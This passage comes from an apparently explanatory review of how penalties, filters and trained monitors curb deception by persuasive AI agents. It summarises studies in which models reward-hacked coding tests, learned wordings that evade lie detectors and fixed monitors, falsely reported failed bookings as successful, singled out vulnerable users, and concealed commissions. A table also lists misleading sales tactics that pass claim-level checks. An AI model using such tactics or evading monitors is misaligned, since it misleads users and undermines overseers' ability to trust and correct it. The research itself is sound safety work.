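Developers can also run the filter during training. Suppose the program replaces each flagged message with a neutral reply that doesn't change the donor's belief, and gives the agent the resulting reward of zero. A fabrication that would have earned 0.8 then earns nothing if the checker catches it, so the filter acts as a penalty equal to the lost reward of 0.8. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, the formula predicts that 3.4 per cent of the trained agent's drafts will be fabrications.

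Under this arrangement, a more persuasive lie loses more reward when caught, so developers don't have to guess how persuasive a lie might become. If misses are random and the reply is neutral, a fabrication earns more on average than an honest message only if it is over ten times as persuasive.

A good fallback message helps the charity but weakens the deterrent during training. If the program replaces a fabricated draft with a prepared honest appeal that raises belief by 0.3, the agent loses only 0.5 by being caught, and the predicted share of fabricated drafts rises to 12 per cent.

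If the program removes flagged drafts from the training data instead of giving them a low reward, the agent learns nothing directly from its failures and the deterrent disappears. Researchers have compared this approach with penalties in other fields, but there appears to be no published direct comparison in persuasion. Wei and colleagues' comparison of safeguards didn't include an output filter.

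#### Forbidden moves in a strategy game

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) is an early comparison of the two methods. The researchers trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game where most possible commands are invalid, such as ordering a unit to move from an empty square. Some agents lost reward for each invalid command, while others had a mask that blocked certain invalid units. The researchers also tested agents trained with the mask after removing it.

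Average reward per game, and invalid choices of unit per game once the mask was gone, from Huang and Ontañón:

| Map size | Penalty of 0.01 | Mask | Mask removed after training | Invalid choices after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. On larger maps, agents usually learned to avoid invalid commands but harvested almost nothing. A penalty of 1 was even worse, and Huang and Ontañón suggest that it discouraged the agents from exploring. Masked agents didn't have this problem because they spent far less of their training on invalid commands.

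The last column shows a drawback of masking. Games lasted at most 200 steps, so on the three larger maps the agents without their mask chose an invalid unit in most steps. This happens because training never adjusts the score of a blocked action, so the agent never learns to avoid it. For example, if an agent has four equally likely actions and receives a reward after choosing one, ordinary training raises that action's score by 0.75 units and lowers each of the others by 0.25. If a mask blocks one of the other three, the chosen action's score rises by 0.67, the two remaining scores fall by 0.33 each, and the blocked action's score stays the same.

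The penalty's failure on large maps is probably weak evidence about persuasive agents. On the largest map, a randomly chosen unit was valid only about once in 300 attempts, whereas a language model usually writes plenty of acceptable messages from the start. The return of invalid commands is more relevant, and the same problem could be worse in a persuasive agent, because a fabrication may win a donation while an invalid command earns nothing in the game.

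#### Discarding or penalising in language-model training

*Steering RL Training* (2025), an Alignment Forum post, offers a closer comparison from programming. It describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that earned reward for solving coding problems but could exploit a loophole by replacing the function that tested its answers. Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09 per cent of responses. After training with no safeguard, it cheated in 79 per cent.

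The researchers tried two safeguards, a penalty and screening. The penalty subtracted the value of a correct answer from the reward for any response that the checker flagged. Screening discarded flagged responses so that they had no effect on training. With a perfect checker, the penalty kept cheating at about zero, while screening let it rise to 0.9 per cent. Under screening, the model was never rewarded for a response that counted as cheating, but it was rewarded for responses that replaced the test function and also solved the problem, and these became more common. A persuasive agent might develop in a similar way if screening removed every fabricated statistic but training still rewarded appeals built around dramatic, real figures.

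Across all the checkers in *Steering RL Training*, cheating exceeded 20 per cent in four screening runs and one penalty run. In one screening run, the checker raised many false alarms and the program eventually discarded more than half of the responses, so undetected cheating made up much of what remained and had a large influence on training. Penalties failed when they were too small. Under GRPO, penalised cheating could still spread if most honest attempts failed and scored even lower. Screening protected less well against cheating than penalties did, but it did slightly less harm to the model's coding ability, a difference of 2.3 percentage points at equal checker accuracy.

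These comparisons rest on three runs for each setup. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested the same loophole with ten runs for each setup and twice as many training steps, and got less encouraging results. With an ordinary penalty, the model ended up cheating in most runs, whether the checker was a language model or a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity). Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but increased the model's incentive to evade the checker. When the penalty was proportional to the checker's score and had double weight, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40 per cent of runs.

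Screening's one advantage in these experiments was that it stopped the model from learning to change its internal activity in ways that misled the probe. Cheating still got through where the probe was already inaccurate. With a language model as the checker, screening brought no benefit.

Wong and colleagues also compared random misses with blind spots. They built artificial checkers by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn and exploit, unlike those of a real checker. Artificial checkers with 90 or 70 per cent accuracy matched or outperformed real checkers that had been at least as accurate before training. The arithmetic resembles the three-message example. With the 90 per cent checker, cheating earned an average reward of about 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, so the penalty made honesty the better strategy.

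Of these tasks, writing short biographies of famous people was the closest to fabrication. The reward combined the number of facts in a biography, the share of them supported by a Wikipedia extract and the quality of the writing. When Wong and colleagues doubled the weight on the number of facts, the model without a safeguard began adding invented dates, awards and institutions, and the share of supported facts fell from 23 to 11 per cent.

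An ordinary penalty based on a language model's verdicts did nothing to prevent this. A penalty that used a more capable checker, a lower threshold for flagging and easier subjects stopped it almost completely, and the supported share rose to 32 per cent. Screening with a probe reduced the problem only slightly, mostly because the probe caught only about 30 per cent of the fabrications that emerged in training. A penalty using the same probe worked slightly better.

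## What economic models of persuasion predict

The calculations in the last two sections gave each kind of message a fixed effect on the listener, but real listeners may adjust. A buyer who knows that a seller can't lie may wonder what the seller is leaving out, and a buyer who expects exaggeration may discount it. Economists have studied both situations since the early 1980s, using games in which a sender has private information and a receiver must decide what to do after hearing the sender's message.

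A used-car sale can illustrate the main models. The car's quality is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The seller has an inspection report that gives the number, but the buyer hasn't seen it. The buyer offers a price equal to their estimate of the quality, so the seller always wants a higher estimate. The figures for this example are illustrative calculations.

### When statements must be true

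Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, was one of the first to analyse a rule under which sellers may withhold information but not lie. The rule seems to leave plenty of room for deception, since the owner of a bad car can just keep quiet. But if buyers are sceptical, silence stops working:

1. Suppose every seller keeps quiet. The buyer can only guess the average, which is 50.
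2. Sellers with cars above 50 would get a better price by showing the report, so they show it.
3. Only cars below 50 now come with silence, so the buyer's estimate for a silent seller falls to 25.
4. Sellers with cars between 25 and 50 now do better by showing the report. The estimate for silence falls to 12.5, and the process repeats.

Economists call this process unravelling. It ends when the buyer takes silence to mean a quality of 0. By then every seller with a better car has disclosed its quality, so the buyer knows the quality of every car.

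Vague statements unravel in the same way. A seller with a car of quality 70 could truthfully say that its quality is "at least 40", but a sceptical buyer would assume exactly 40, because a seller with a better number would have given it. The sales agent's palter about the faulty transmission would fail for the same reason. A buyer who hears that a mechanic inspected the car last month, but not what the mechanic found, would assume the worst.

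### Why silence can still mislead

Unravelling depends on several conditions, one of which is that disclosure costs nothing. If showing the report costs the seller the equivalent of 5 points, sellers with cars below 10 won't show it.

The buyer must also know that the seller has a report. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) cites a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye for the point that silence becomes ambiguous when evidence is sometimes unavailable. Suppose a quarter of sellers have no report and can't prove it. Of 100 typical sellers, 50 show their reports, 25 have none, and 25 hide reports of quality below 33. The cars without reports average 50 and those with hidden reports average about 17, so the buyer correctly estimates the average silent car at 33. No seller hiding a report gains by showing it, because the report would lower the buyer's estimate.

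When sellers stay silent, the buyer's estimate of 33 is right on average but wrong for nearly every car. A car of quality 5 sells as though its quality were 33, although its seller has said nothing false. Sellers who really have no report are underpaid, because their cars are worth 50 on average but also sell for 33.

Unravelling also requires buyers to be sceptical enough. Suppose half of them always take silence to mean an average car, and sellers can't tell which buyers these are. Sellers with cars below 33 now keep quiet. Sceptical buyers correctly estimate these cars at 17, their true average, but credulous buyers estimate them at 50. If only a quarter of buyers are credulous, only sellers with cars below 20 keep quiet, but credulous buyers overestimate those cars by 40 points on average instead of 33.

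People seem to be too trusting when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which senders could choose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. A donor who gives to a charity after talking to a chatbot may never get such feedback, because they have no easy way to find out what the chatbot left out.

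### When lying is possible but costly

Under a reward penalty, an AI agent can still lie, but lying lowers its reward. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this situation. The sender can claim any quality, but larger lies reduce its payoff more. This reduction might come from random audits, the effort of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying.

In Kartik's worked example, with quality measured from 0 to 1, the seller's payoff is

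−(estimate − quality − *b*)² − *k* × (claim − quality)².

The first term gives the seller a reason to exaggerate, because the seller most wants the buyer's estimate to exceed the true quality by *b*. The second term is a penalty for lying, weighted by *k*. In the used-car example, *b* is 1, the full width of the scale, so the seller always wants a higher estimate.

How far the seller exaggerates depends on the balance between the two terms. When the buyer's estimate is accurate, raising it slightly increases the seller's payoff by 2*b* per unit. Raising the claim slightly adds a penalty of 2*k* × (claim − quality) per unit. The two are equal when the claim exceeds the quality by *b*/*k*. If *k* is 10, this gap is 0.1, so most sellers overclaim by about 10 points on the 100-point scale, although those with the very worst cars overclaim by less.

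A buyer who understands this subtracts the 10 points. When the seller of a car of quality 60 claims 70, the buyer correctly concludes that it is a 60. The seller gains nothing from the lie and still incurs the penalty for lying, but telling the truth would be worse, because the buyer would take an honest claim of 60 to mean 50.

This breaks down near the top of the scale because no one can claim more than 100. When *k* is 10, every seller with a car above about 84 claims 100. The buyer can't tell these cars apart and estimates them all at 92, so a perfect car sells for too little and an 85 for too much. Kartik proves that some bunching at the top remains for any finite cost of lying.

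Illustrative results for the used car, calculated from Kartik's formulas with *b* = 1:

| Cost of lying (*k*) | Overclaiming by sellers who don't claim 100 | Cars whose sellers claim 100 | Buyer's estimate after a claim of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or less | — | All | 50 |
| 2 | Up to 39 points | Above 35 | 68 |
| 10 | About 10 points | Above 84 | 92 |
| 20 | About 5 points | Above 92 | 96 |

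Raising the cost from 10 to 20 halves the exaggeration. When the cost is very low, every seller claims 100 and the buyer learns nothing from the claim.

The gradual decline depends on the average penalty rising disproportionately with the size of the lie. Kartik notes that this would happen if the chance of detection were fixed and the penalty for a detected lie rose steeply with its size. The penalty described earlier is the same λ for every detected violation. If the checker is no more likely to catch a large lie than a small one, a seller with a car of quality 60 faces the same average penalty for claiming 61 as for claiming 100, and so has no reason to keep the exaggeration small. To get the behaviour in the table, developers would need a penalty that grows with the size of the error, or a checker that catches large errors much more often.

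Some laboratory evidence supports Kartik's model. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) ran a communication game in which senders could use free messages, spend money to make themselves more credible, or both. Senders preferred free messages, and tended to spend money only when their interests diverged further from the receivers'. Kartik's model fitted the results better than the other explanations the researchers considered. This suggests that people behave as though lying itself makes them worse off, but a language model may not behave this way.

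### Omission or exaggeration

Kartik also connects the two rules by letting the sender stay silent at no cost. In the outcome he analyses, the buyer assumes that a silent seller has the worst possible car, so sellers still prefer to exaggerate. As the cost of lying rises towards infinity, their claims approach the full honesty that unravelling produces.

Sellers who may only make true statements therefore deceive by omission, which mostly hides the worst cars. If they can lie but face a finite penalty for it, they exaggerate instead, and this affects nearly every car.

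The rules also differ in how well they protect credulous buyers. Suppose a market has one credulous buyer among many sceptics, and each seller makes the same statement to everyone. Under the truth rule, sellers disclose their reports to satisfy the sceptics, and the credulous buyer benefits too. Under a lying cost with *k* at 10, sellers inflate their claims because the sceptics will discount them, and the credulous buyer overestimates most cars by about 10 points. The truth rule loses this advantage if sellers talk to each buyer privately and can recognise the credulous one, because they can then hide the reports of all cars below 50 from that buyer alone. A chatbot's conversations are usually private, so one customer's sceptical questions may do little to protect the next.

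A hard output constraint matches the truth rule only for claims that the checker judges correctly. Where the checker can't detect false claims, the agent can say anything without consequence. Economists call this cheap talk, and it corresponds to the top row of the table, where every seller claims 100.

### Language models in persuasion games

Mahmud and colleagues tested language models in a game that mixes these conditions. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a used car, a job applicant or an insurance claim, and chooses which to state. Each stated fact slightly reduces the sender's payoff. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver can check only a few of those per game before estimating all the facts. The sender incurs a penalty if a check proves it wrong. Five commercial models played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing.

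Behaviour of each model as sender in the 12-fact game, from Mahmud and colleagues (the first three measures are weighted by each fact's importance to the sender):

| Sender | Facts left out | Misstatement of checkable facts | Misstatement of uncheckable facts | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
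| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

The language models evidently differ in how reluctant they are to lie. GPT-4.1-mini misstated nothing, even when its claims couldn't be checked, but it left out about half of the information. Grok misstated uncheckable facts most of all. A lying-cost model that assigns every sender the same *k* would describe these senders poorly unless training had imposed that cost on all of them.

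The models responded to incentives much as the theory assumes. Mahmud and colleagues changed the rules of the game with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When they removed the checks and the cost of making claims, Grok's false statements increased sharply. When they gave the receiver the true value of every fact Grok mentioned, false statements about checkable facts largely disappeared, but Grok left out more and disclosed selectively. The theory predicts this shift from falsehood to omission, although the test covered only one pair of models.

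The receiver's estimates were still most accurate under the truth rule and least accurate with no checks. In this game, the extra omissions reduced accuracy less than the falsehoods they replaced.

The assumption of a sceptical listener fits less well. In the 24-fact game, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini, acting as receivers, estimated missing facts at almost exactly their average values. Their scores for how far the estimates fell below average were between −0.02 and 0.00. A missing fact isn't always unfavourable in this game, because a sender may leave it out to save the cost of stating it. But senders left out at least half of the information in the larger game, and these receivers drew almost no unfavourable conclusion from the omissions. The simulated juror in Wei and colleagues' courtroom game was at least as trusting.

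The theory also assumes that both sides settle into strategies that neither gains by changing. In the 12-fact game, one pairing met this condition, with Kimi as sender and Gemini as receiver. In the 24-fact game, no pairing did. At least one side could always have done better with a different model, and the best replacements formed a cycle. The buyer in the used-car example can discount claims precisely only by knowing how much sellers exaggerate, which is hard to learn if the sellers keep changing.

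In another branch of the theory, called Bayesian persuasion, the sender chooses a disclosure rule before learning the facts and must then follow it. The receiver knows the rule. Suppose the buyer will buy only a car with an expected quality of at least 60. With no information, the buyer expects 50 and never buys. With full disclosure, 40 per cent of cars sell. But the seller could commit to a test that passes every car above 20 and reports nothing else. The cars that pass have an average quality of 60, so 80 per cent of cars sell, and the seller hasn't lied or misled the buyer about what a pass means.

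*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used this theory to design debates about controversial claims between two language models, a sender and a receiver. Stronger senders, such as DeepSeek-R1, changed the receiver's beliefs more and adapted what they revealed as the conversation went on. Reinforcement learning made a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, comparable to large models in persuasiveness, and its gains carried over to receivers it hadn't trained against. Forty-five people reviewed 149 of the conversations, and their assessments supported treating the receiver's changes of mind as reasonable in direction and size.

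A trained model's policy is something like a disclosure rule. But the receiver in Cheng and You's training setup sees only the message and the background to the debate, not the sender's policy, so it can't work out what the sender would have said if the facts had been different. The reward also depends only on how much the message shifts the receiver's view, not on accuracy. The training therefore doesn't enforce the honesty the theory assumes.

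## How false impressions get past each method

Economic theory predicts that senders who can't lie will mislead by leaving things out. Omission is one of several ways to create a false impression while still passing a claim-level checker. How often an agent uses these tactics depends largely on whether anything in its development rewards getting past the checker.

### What a claim-level check lets through

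Suppose a buyer asks the sales agent whether the used car is reliable. The dealer's records list new tyres, an inspection last month that found a faulty transmission, and 200 miles of motorway driving since then.

Illustrative replies that a claim-level checker might pass:

| Kind | The agent's reply | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Praises the new tyres and doesn't mention the transmission | There is no claim about the transmission to test |
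| Misleading selection | Says that a mechanic inspected the car last month and it has covered 200 miles since | Both statements match the records |
| Implication | Asks, "Would I sell you a car that couldn't get you home?" | A question makes no claim |
| Vagueness | Says that the car runs well for its age | Nothing in the records settles what "well" means |
| Unverifiable claim | Says that the last owner loved driving it | The records neither support nor contradict it |
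| Pressure | Urges the buyer to sign today | A request is neither true nor false |

A checker can catch the omission only if it has a list of facts that every buyer must hear, because any message leaves out most of what the records contain. Catching the misleading selection and the implication requires the message-level check described earlier. The unverifiable claim is easier to stop, because a checker that requires support for every claim would flag it as a fabrication. It gets through only if the developers allow claims marked "not enough evidence".

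Vague praise is harder to deal with because it fairly describes many cars, so blocking it everywhere would cause many false alarms. Pressure to sign today leaves the buyer no time to get a second opinion, so they are less likely to correct a false belief about the transmission, even though the pressure didn't create it.

### Retries and selection behind a filter

A filter added after training doesn't affect what the agent writes, so deceptive messages get past it only as often as the checker misses them.

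This changes if the program returns the draft to the agent for revision with the failed claim marked. The agent still has instructions to sell the car, and the smallest change that passes the check may be to replace the false claim with a vague one.

In an illustrative case, 50 of 100 first drafts contain an explicit false claim, 10 are misleadingly vague and 40 are honest. The checker catches 90 per cent of the drafts with false claims and 10 per cent of the vague ones, and raises no false alarms, so it rejects 46 drafts. If the program requests new drafts until one passes, 9 per cent of the messages sent contain an explicit false claim and 17 per cent are misleadingly vague. If the agent instead receives the objections and has one chance to revise, and half of its revisions are vague and half are honest, only 5 of the 100 conversations end with an explicit false claim, but about 30 end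 with a misleadingly vague message. The checker would record fewer false claims than when the program requests new drafts, but more buyers would be misled.

In this example, feedback would reduce the number of misleading messages if fewer than about 29 per cent of the revisions were vague. That is more likely if the agent has something true to say instead. Furumai and colleagues' fundraising chatbot, for instance, searched for a real story to replace an invented one.

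Developers can encourage evasion without training a model against the checker or showing it any verdicts. Suppose they run three versions of the sales agent behind the same filter and keep whichever raises buyers' interest most. An honest version raises it by 10 points. A version that relies on false claims would raise it by 16, but the filter replaces nine in ten of its messages with a neutral reply, so its average is 1.6. A version that relies on misleading truths raises interest by 14, and the filter blocks none of its messages, so the developers keep that one.

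### Training on what a judge approves

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a similar kind of selection, but repeated it over many rounds and trained the model on the results. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked to simulated users, and another model rated each conversation as the user would. Training then made the best-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and the worst-rated sixteenth less likely.

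In one task, users asked the model to book a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event tickets. The booking software always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. During training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as though nothing had gone wrong, or suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another task, users asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

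The model also learned which users to mislead. In a task that resembled therapy, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify them from their background details and behaved well with everyone else, so a random audit of its conversations would have found little wrong. In a variant where half of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them by whether they liked red or blue, which was the only clue.

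Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and removed the ones it rated harmful from the training data. In the booking task, the model no longer learned to falsely claim success, but it learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as deception. This happened even though the judge could see the error message, and its instructions explained that the user couldn't and gave hiding errors as an example of deception.

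The researchers tried four versions of the judge:

- one with a general instruction to look for harm;
- one with a written set of principles;
- one that scored harm on a five-point scale and had a low threshold for removal;
- one whose rejected conversations became examples of what not to do.

Of the four versions, the one that used rejected conversations as bad examples is the closest to a reward penalty. None was clearly the best, and the model learned to steer users away from booking under all four.

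The judge was more accurate in the therapy task and in one about politics, where the conversations it approved were much less harmful than average. The model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that the judge approved. A checker can therefore judge most messages correctly and still let through enough misleading ones for a model to learn from.

The judge screened training data and didn't block any messages to users, so the experiment didn't test an output filter. The model had sometimes discouraged users from booking before the researchers introduced the judge, so the judge seems to have made an existing tactic more common by removing a competing one. Because the users were simulated and the booking software failed every time, the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

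Standard tests could easily have missed the change, because the trained models often scored about the same as the original on tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

### Training against a lie detector

Under a reward penalty, the model can drift during training towards wordings that the checker misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) investigated when this happens and when training makes the model honest instead.

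They built a collection of about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a software fault, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Their lie detector is a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activity at the end of an answer. It influenced training through the labels:

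1. Expensive labellers, who can recognise lies, label 5 per cent of the examples, and the researchers train the detector on these.
2. The detector examines the remaining examples. When it flags an answer, the expensive labellers review it, and a lie caught this way receives a value of −1.
3. Cheap labellers judge the other answers. They prefer lies to the truth, so an undetected lie receives a value of 2 and a truthful answer a value of 1.
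4. A program turns the values into preferences. The higher an answer's value compared with its rival's, the more likely the program is to mark it as preferred. An undetected lie beats the truth about 73 per cent of the time and a detected lie about 12 per cent. (The paper gives 5 per cent for detected lies, but its formula and values imply 12.)

All the labellers were simulated. The researchers trained models on the labellers' preferences with either DPO or GRPO. For GRPO, they also trained a reward model on the same preferences and used it to score the answers of the model being trained.

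Results for three trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Cundy and Gleave:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied in 22 per cent of its answers. GRPO made it either much more honest or much less, depending on the detector. When the detection rate fell below a threshold, the result changed abruptly, and GRPO produced models that lied more than 85 per cent of the time. The paper gives this threshold as about 60, 70 or 75 per cent in different places, so it is known only approximately. Under DPO, lying increased gradually as detection got worse, but stayed below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates.

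#### Why the models lied

The GRPO model lied because it had learned which lies escape the detector, not because a random lie is worth more than the truth on average. The detector used in its training caught almost none of its lies. If a detector catches a share *t* of lies, a lie chosen at random is worth 2 − 3*t* on average, which exceeds the truth's value of 1 only when *t* is below one third. At a detection rate of 57 per cent, a random lie is worth 0.29, so a model that couldn't predict the detector's verdicts would do better to be honest.

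DPO gave the model much less opportunity to learn this, because it used only prepared answers and never tested whether the model's own new wordings would get through.

The pull towards the starting model mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 70 per cent, about 90 per cent of answers were undetected lies when the pull's coefficient β was below 0.05, but strengthening the pull brought lying close to zero. At a detection rate of about 90 per cent, changing β made much less difference. The pull could promote honesty only because the starting model was mostly honest.

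With β at 0.001, every answer followed the same template, which opened with a note of caution and attributed a vague approximation to "initial reports". This resembles the earlier calculation, where a one-in-a-million wording became dominant once the pull was weak enough.

A more accurate reward model made evasion more likely. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the exact values of the answers, GRPO needed a detection rate of about 75 per cent to produce honest models, up from about 60 per cent with the noisier preferences. More capable models might therefore need better detectors, although there was no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

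False alarms may also help a model evade the detector. In a cheaper variant, the expensive labellers didn't review flagged answers, so honest answers that set off the detector were marked down too. The results were similar until the detection rate reached about 90 per cent, but above that one model lied much more. The researchers suggest that the false alarms gave the model more information about what the detector responds to.

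The model trained at 57 per cent detection only partly evaded the detector. Many of its lies fell below the detector's threshold but still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but would also have caused more false alarms.

The experiment counted an answer as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradicted it. A reply that misled by leaving out or selecting facts would count as honest in both the training and the final test. The honest models may therefore have avoided false statements without avoiding the other kinds of reply in the used-car example.

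### A monitor that trains alongside the agent

The detector and the judge in these experiments stayed the same while the model changed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained the checker as well. Their method involves three models:

1. The agent carries out a task and receives a reward for the result.
2. The monitor reads the full record of what the agent did. It either reports no problem or makes an accusation, quoting the behaviour and the evidence and explaining why they show deception.
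3. The verifier, which doesn't change, scores the monitor's report. The monitor gains reward for a well-supported accusation and loses reward for an unsupported one or for missing a problem. The agent loses reward when the verifier supports an accusation.

The monitor trains faster than the agent, so it may adapt to a new form of deception before the agent comes to rely on it.

The main test of deception was a role-play in which the agent had secretly done something wrong and a client asked about the consequences. In one scenario, the agent was a personal shopper that had chosen products for their secret commissions, and the client asked why all of its recommendations came from the same expensive brand. An agent trained against a fixed monitor praised the craftsmanship and heritage of luxury brands and didn't mention the commissions.

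Deception rates in the role-play, from Li and colleagues:

| Agent | Before training | Task reward only | Fixed monitor giving a verdict | Fixed monitor writing accusations | Trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 88.3% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 60.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.9% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 22.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 30.9% | 80.1% | 96.6% | 7.2% |

With the fixed monitor that only gave verdicts, deception fell early in training and then rose sharply. Li and colleagues explain that the monitor reliably caught simple deception, but once a subtler deceptive answer got past it, training reinforced that kind of answer until it dominated. For Qwen3-8B, both fixed monitors did worse than no monitor. Training on the task reward alone had taught that model to confess in most cases.

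A penalty can remove nearly all of a model's false statements and still leave a false impression in place, as the results for Qwen3-4B show. Under the fixed verdict monitor, the share of its answers with a material falsehood fell from 32.7 per cent before training to 0.8 per cent. But the share that directed the client towards innocent explanations rose from 86.2 to 95.3 per cent, and the model never admitted what it had done.

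The trained monitor held deception to between 6 and 9 per cent for all three agents. A weaker monitor, Qwen2.5-3B, held it to 5.6 per cent with the Qwen3-8B agent. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, measured these rates and agreed with human annotators on 93.3 per cent of 480 samples. Using a separate evaluator makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned to evade their own monitor and verifier. Wei and colleagues' courtroom study had no such evaluator.

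The agents' task scores, which came from a reward model that rated helpfulness and safety, were lower than with the task reward alone. They dropped from 1.80 to −0.15 for Gemma-3-4B, from 2.38 to −0.90 for Qwen3-4B and from 3.16 to 2.41 for Qwen3-8B, though all three agents still scored higher than before training. These drops probably overstate the loss of usefulness, because the reward model can give high scores to convincing cover stories.

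#### How accurate the verifier must be

A trained monitor still needs an accurate fixed verifier to learn from. Li and colleagues prove that every stable outcome has an honest agent and an accurate monitor if two conditions hold. First, the verifier's average score for any possible report must differ from the correct score by less than half the reward for a correct accusation, so that an accurate report always earns more than an inaccurate one. Second, the penalty must outweigh whatever the agent gains by deceiving. The proof also assumes that an honest agent can do the task as well as any other. The researchers acknowledge that getting training to reach such an outcome in practice remains an open problem.

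The researchers tested how much the verifier matters by removing one of its features at a time in a question-answering task where a forbidden tool gives the agent the correct answer. The complete verifier checks that the monitor's quotations are exact, tests whether the quoted evidence supports the accusation, and reasons in writing before scoring.

Effect of removing parts of the verifier, from Li and colleagues:

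| Verifier | Valid reports rejected | Invalid reports approved | Agent used the forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.8% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| No check of quotations | 2.5% | 50.6% | 99.9% |
| No written reasoning | 87.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| No structured test of the evidence | 9.0% | 4.3% | 0.1% |

Both the quotation checks and the written reasoning were essential. The structured test of the evidence barely affected misuse of the tool, but with it the agent answered 47 per cent of questions correctly without cheating, up from 41 per cent.

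The pattern fits the theorem, but the measured error rates can't establish that the theorem's condition holds, because they are averages and the condition applies to every possible report. Rejecting a valid accusation makes the score wrong by twice the reward, so the verifier must reject each valid accusation less than a quarter of the time. A verifier with an average error rate of 8.8 per cent could still reject every accusation about one kind of deception, which would violate the condition.

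### When a penalty is easier to evade than a filter

It is tempting to conclude that penalties are always easier to evade than filters. These experiments suggest that training finds a way past the checker only when deception pays and several other conditions hold:

- The checker's misses follow a pattern that the model can learn.
- The model tries out its own messages during training and learns which ones escape.
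- The pull towards an honest starting model is too weak to prevent the change.
- The checker doesn't adapt.

Changing one of these conditions can be enough to produce mostly honest models. Cundy and Gleave did so by improving the detector, strengthening the pull toward the original model, or using DPO, and Li and colleagues did so by training the monitor. Wong and colleagues' artificial checkers made random errors, so the first condition was missing.

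Filters are harder to evade only if the agent never learns from its rejections and nobody selects versions of it by how persuasive their filtered output is. Commercial developers may find the second condition hard to meet, because comparing sales between versions is a common way to improve a product.

None of these studies rewarded belief shift directly. Williams and colleagues rewarded user satisfaction, Cundy and Gleave rewarded answers that labellers preferred, and Li and colleagues rewarded well-rated explanations, correct answers and suitable purchases. The pressures are similar to those on a persuasive agent, but the exact thresholds may not carry over. Wei and colleagues did train their penalised prosecutors to persuade, using GRPO, a weak pull and a fixed auditor. Those conditions favour evasion, although nobody has shown that the prosecutors learned it.

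The comparison also depends on which model's output is filtered. Suppose developers use a detector like Cundy and Gleave's as a filter, and it catches 57 per cent of each model's lies with no false alarms. A model that lies in 90 per cent of its drafts would still lie in 79 per cent of the messages sent. The original model, which lies in 22 per cent of its answers, would lie in 11 per cent of the messages sent. Both figures are lower than the 93 per cent measured after GRPO training against a detector of that quality.

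If the detector catches 95 per cent of lies, 31 per cent of the messages sent by the model that usually lies would still contain lies, compared with about 1 per cent for the original model. GRPO training against such a detector led to lies in 8 per cent of answers. At this detection rate, the penalty would therefore leave fewer lies than a filter on a model that has already learned to lie, but more than a filter on one that hasn't.

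## What truthfulness costs in persuasive effect

Restraining a persuasive agent can reduce its influence, and whether that counts as a loss depends on what the agent was arguing for. If a truth rule stops the sales agent from convincing buyers that a faulty transmission is sound, the dealer loses sales, but the rule is meant to prevent those sales. If the same rule makes a charity's chatbot worse at explaining what a vaccine donation achieves, the charity loses money that an honest appeal could have raised. Lost influence also counts as a loss when the conclusion is contestable, such as the right level of a tax, because the rule isn't meant to favour either side.

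### One model arguing for and against conspiracy theories

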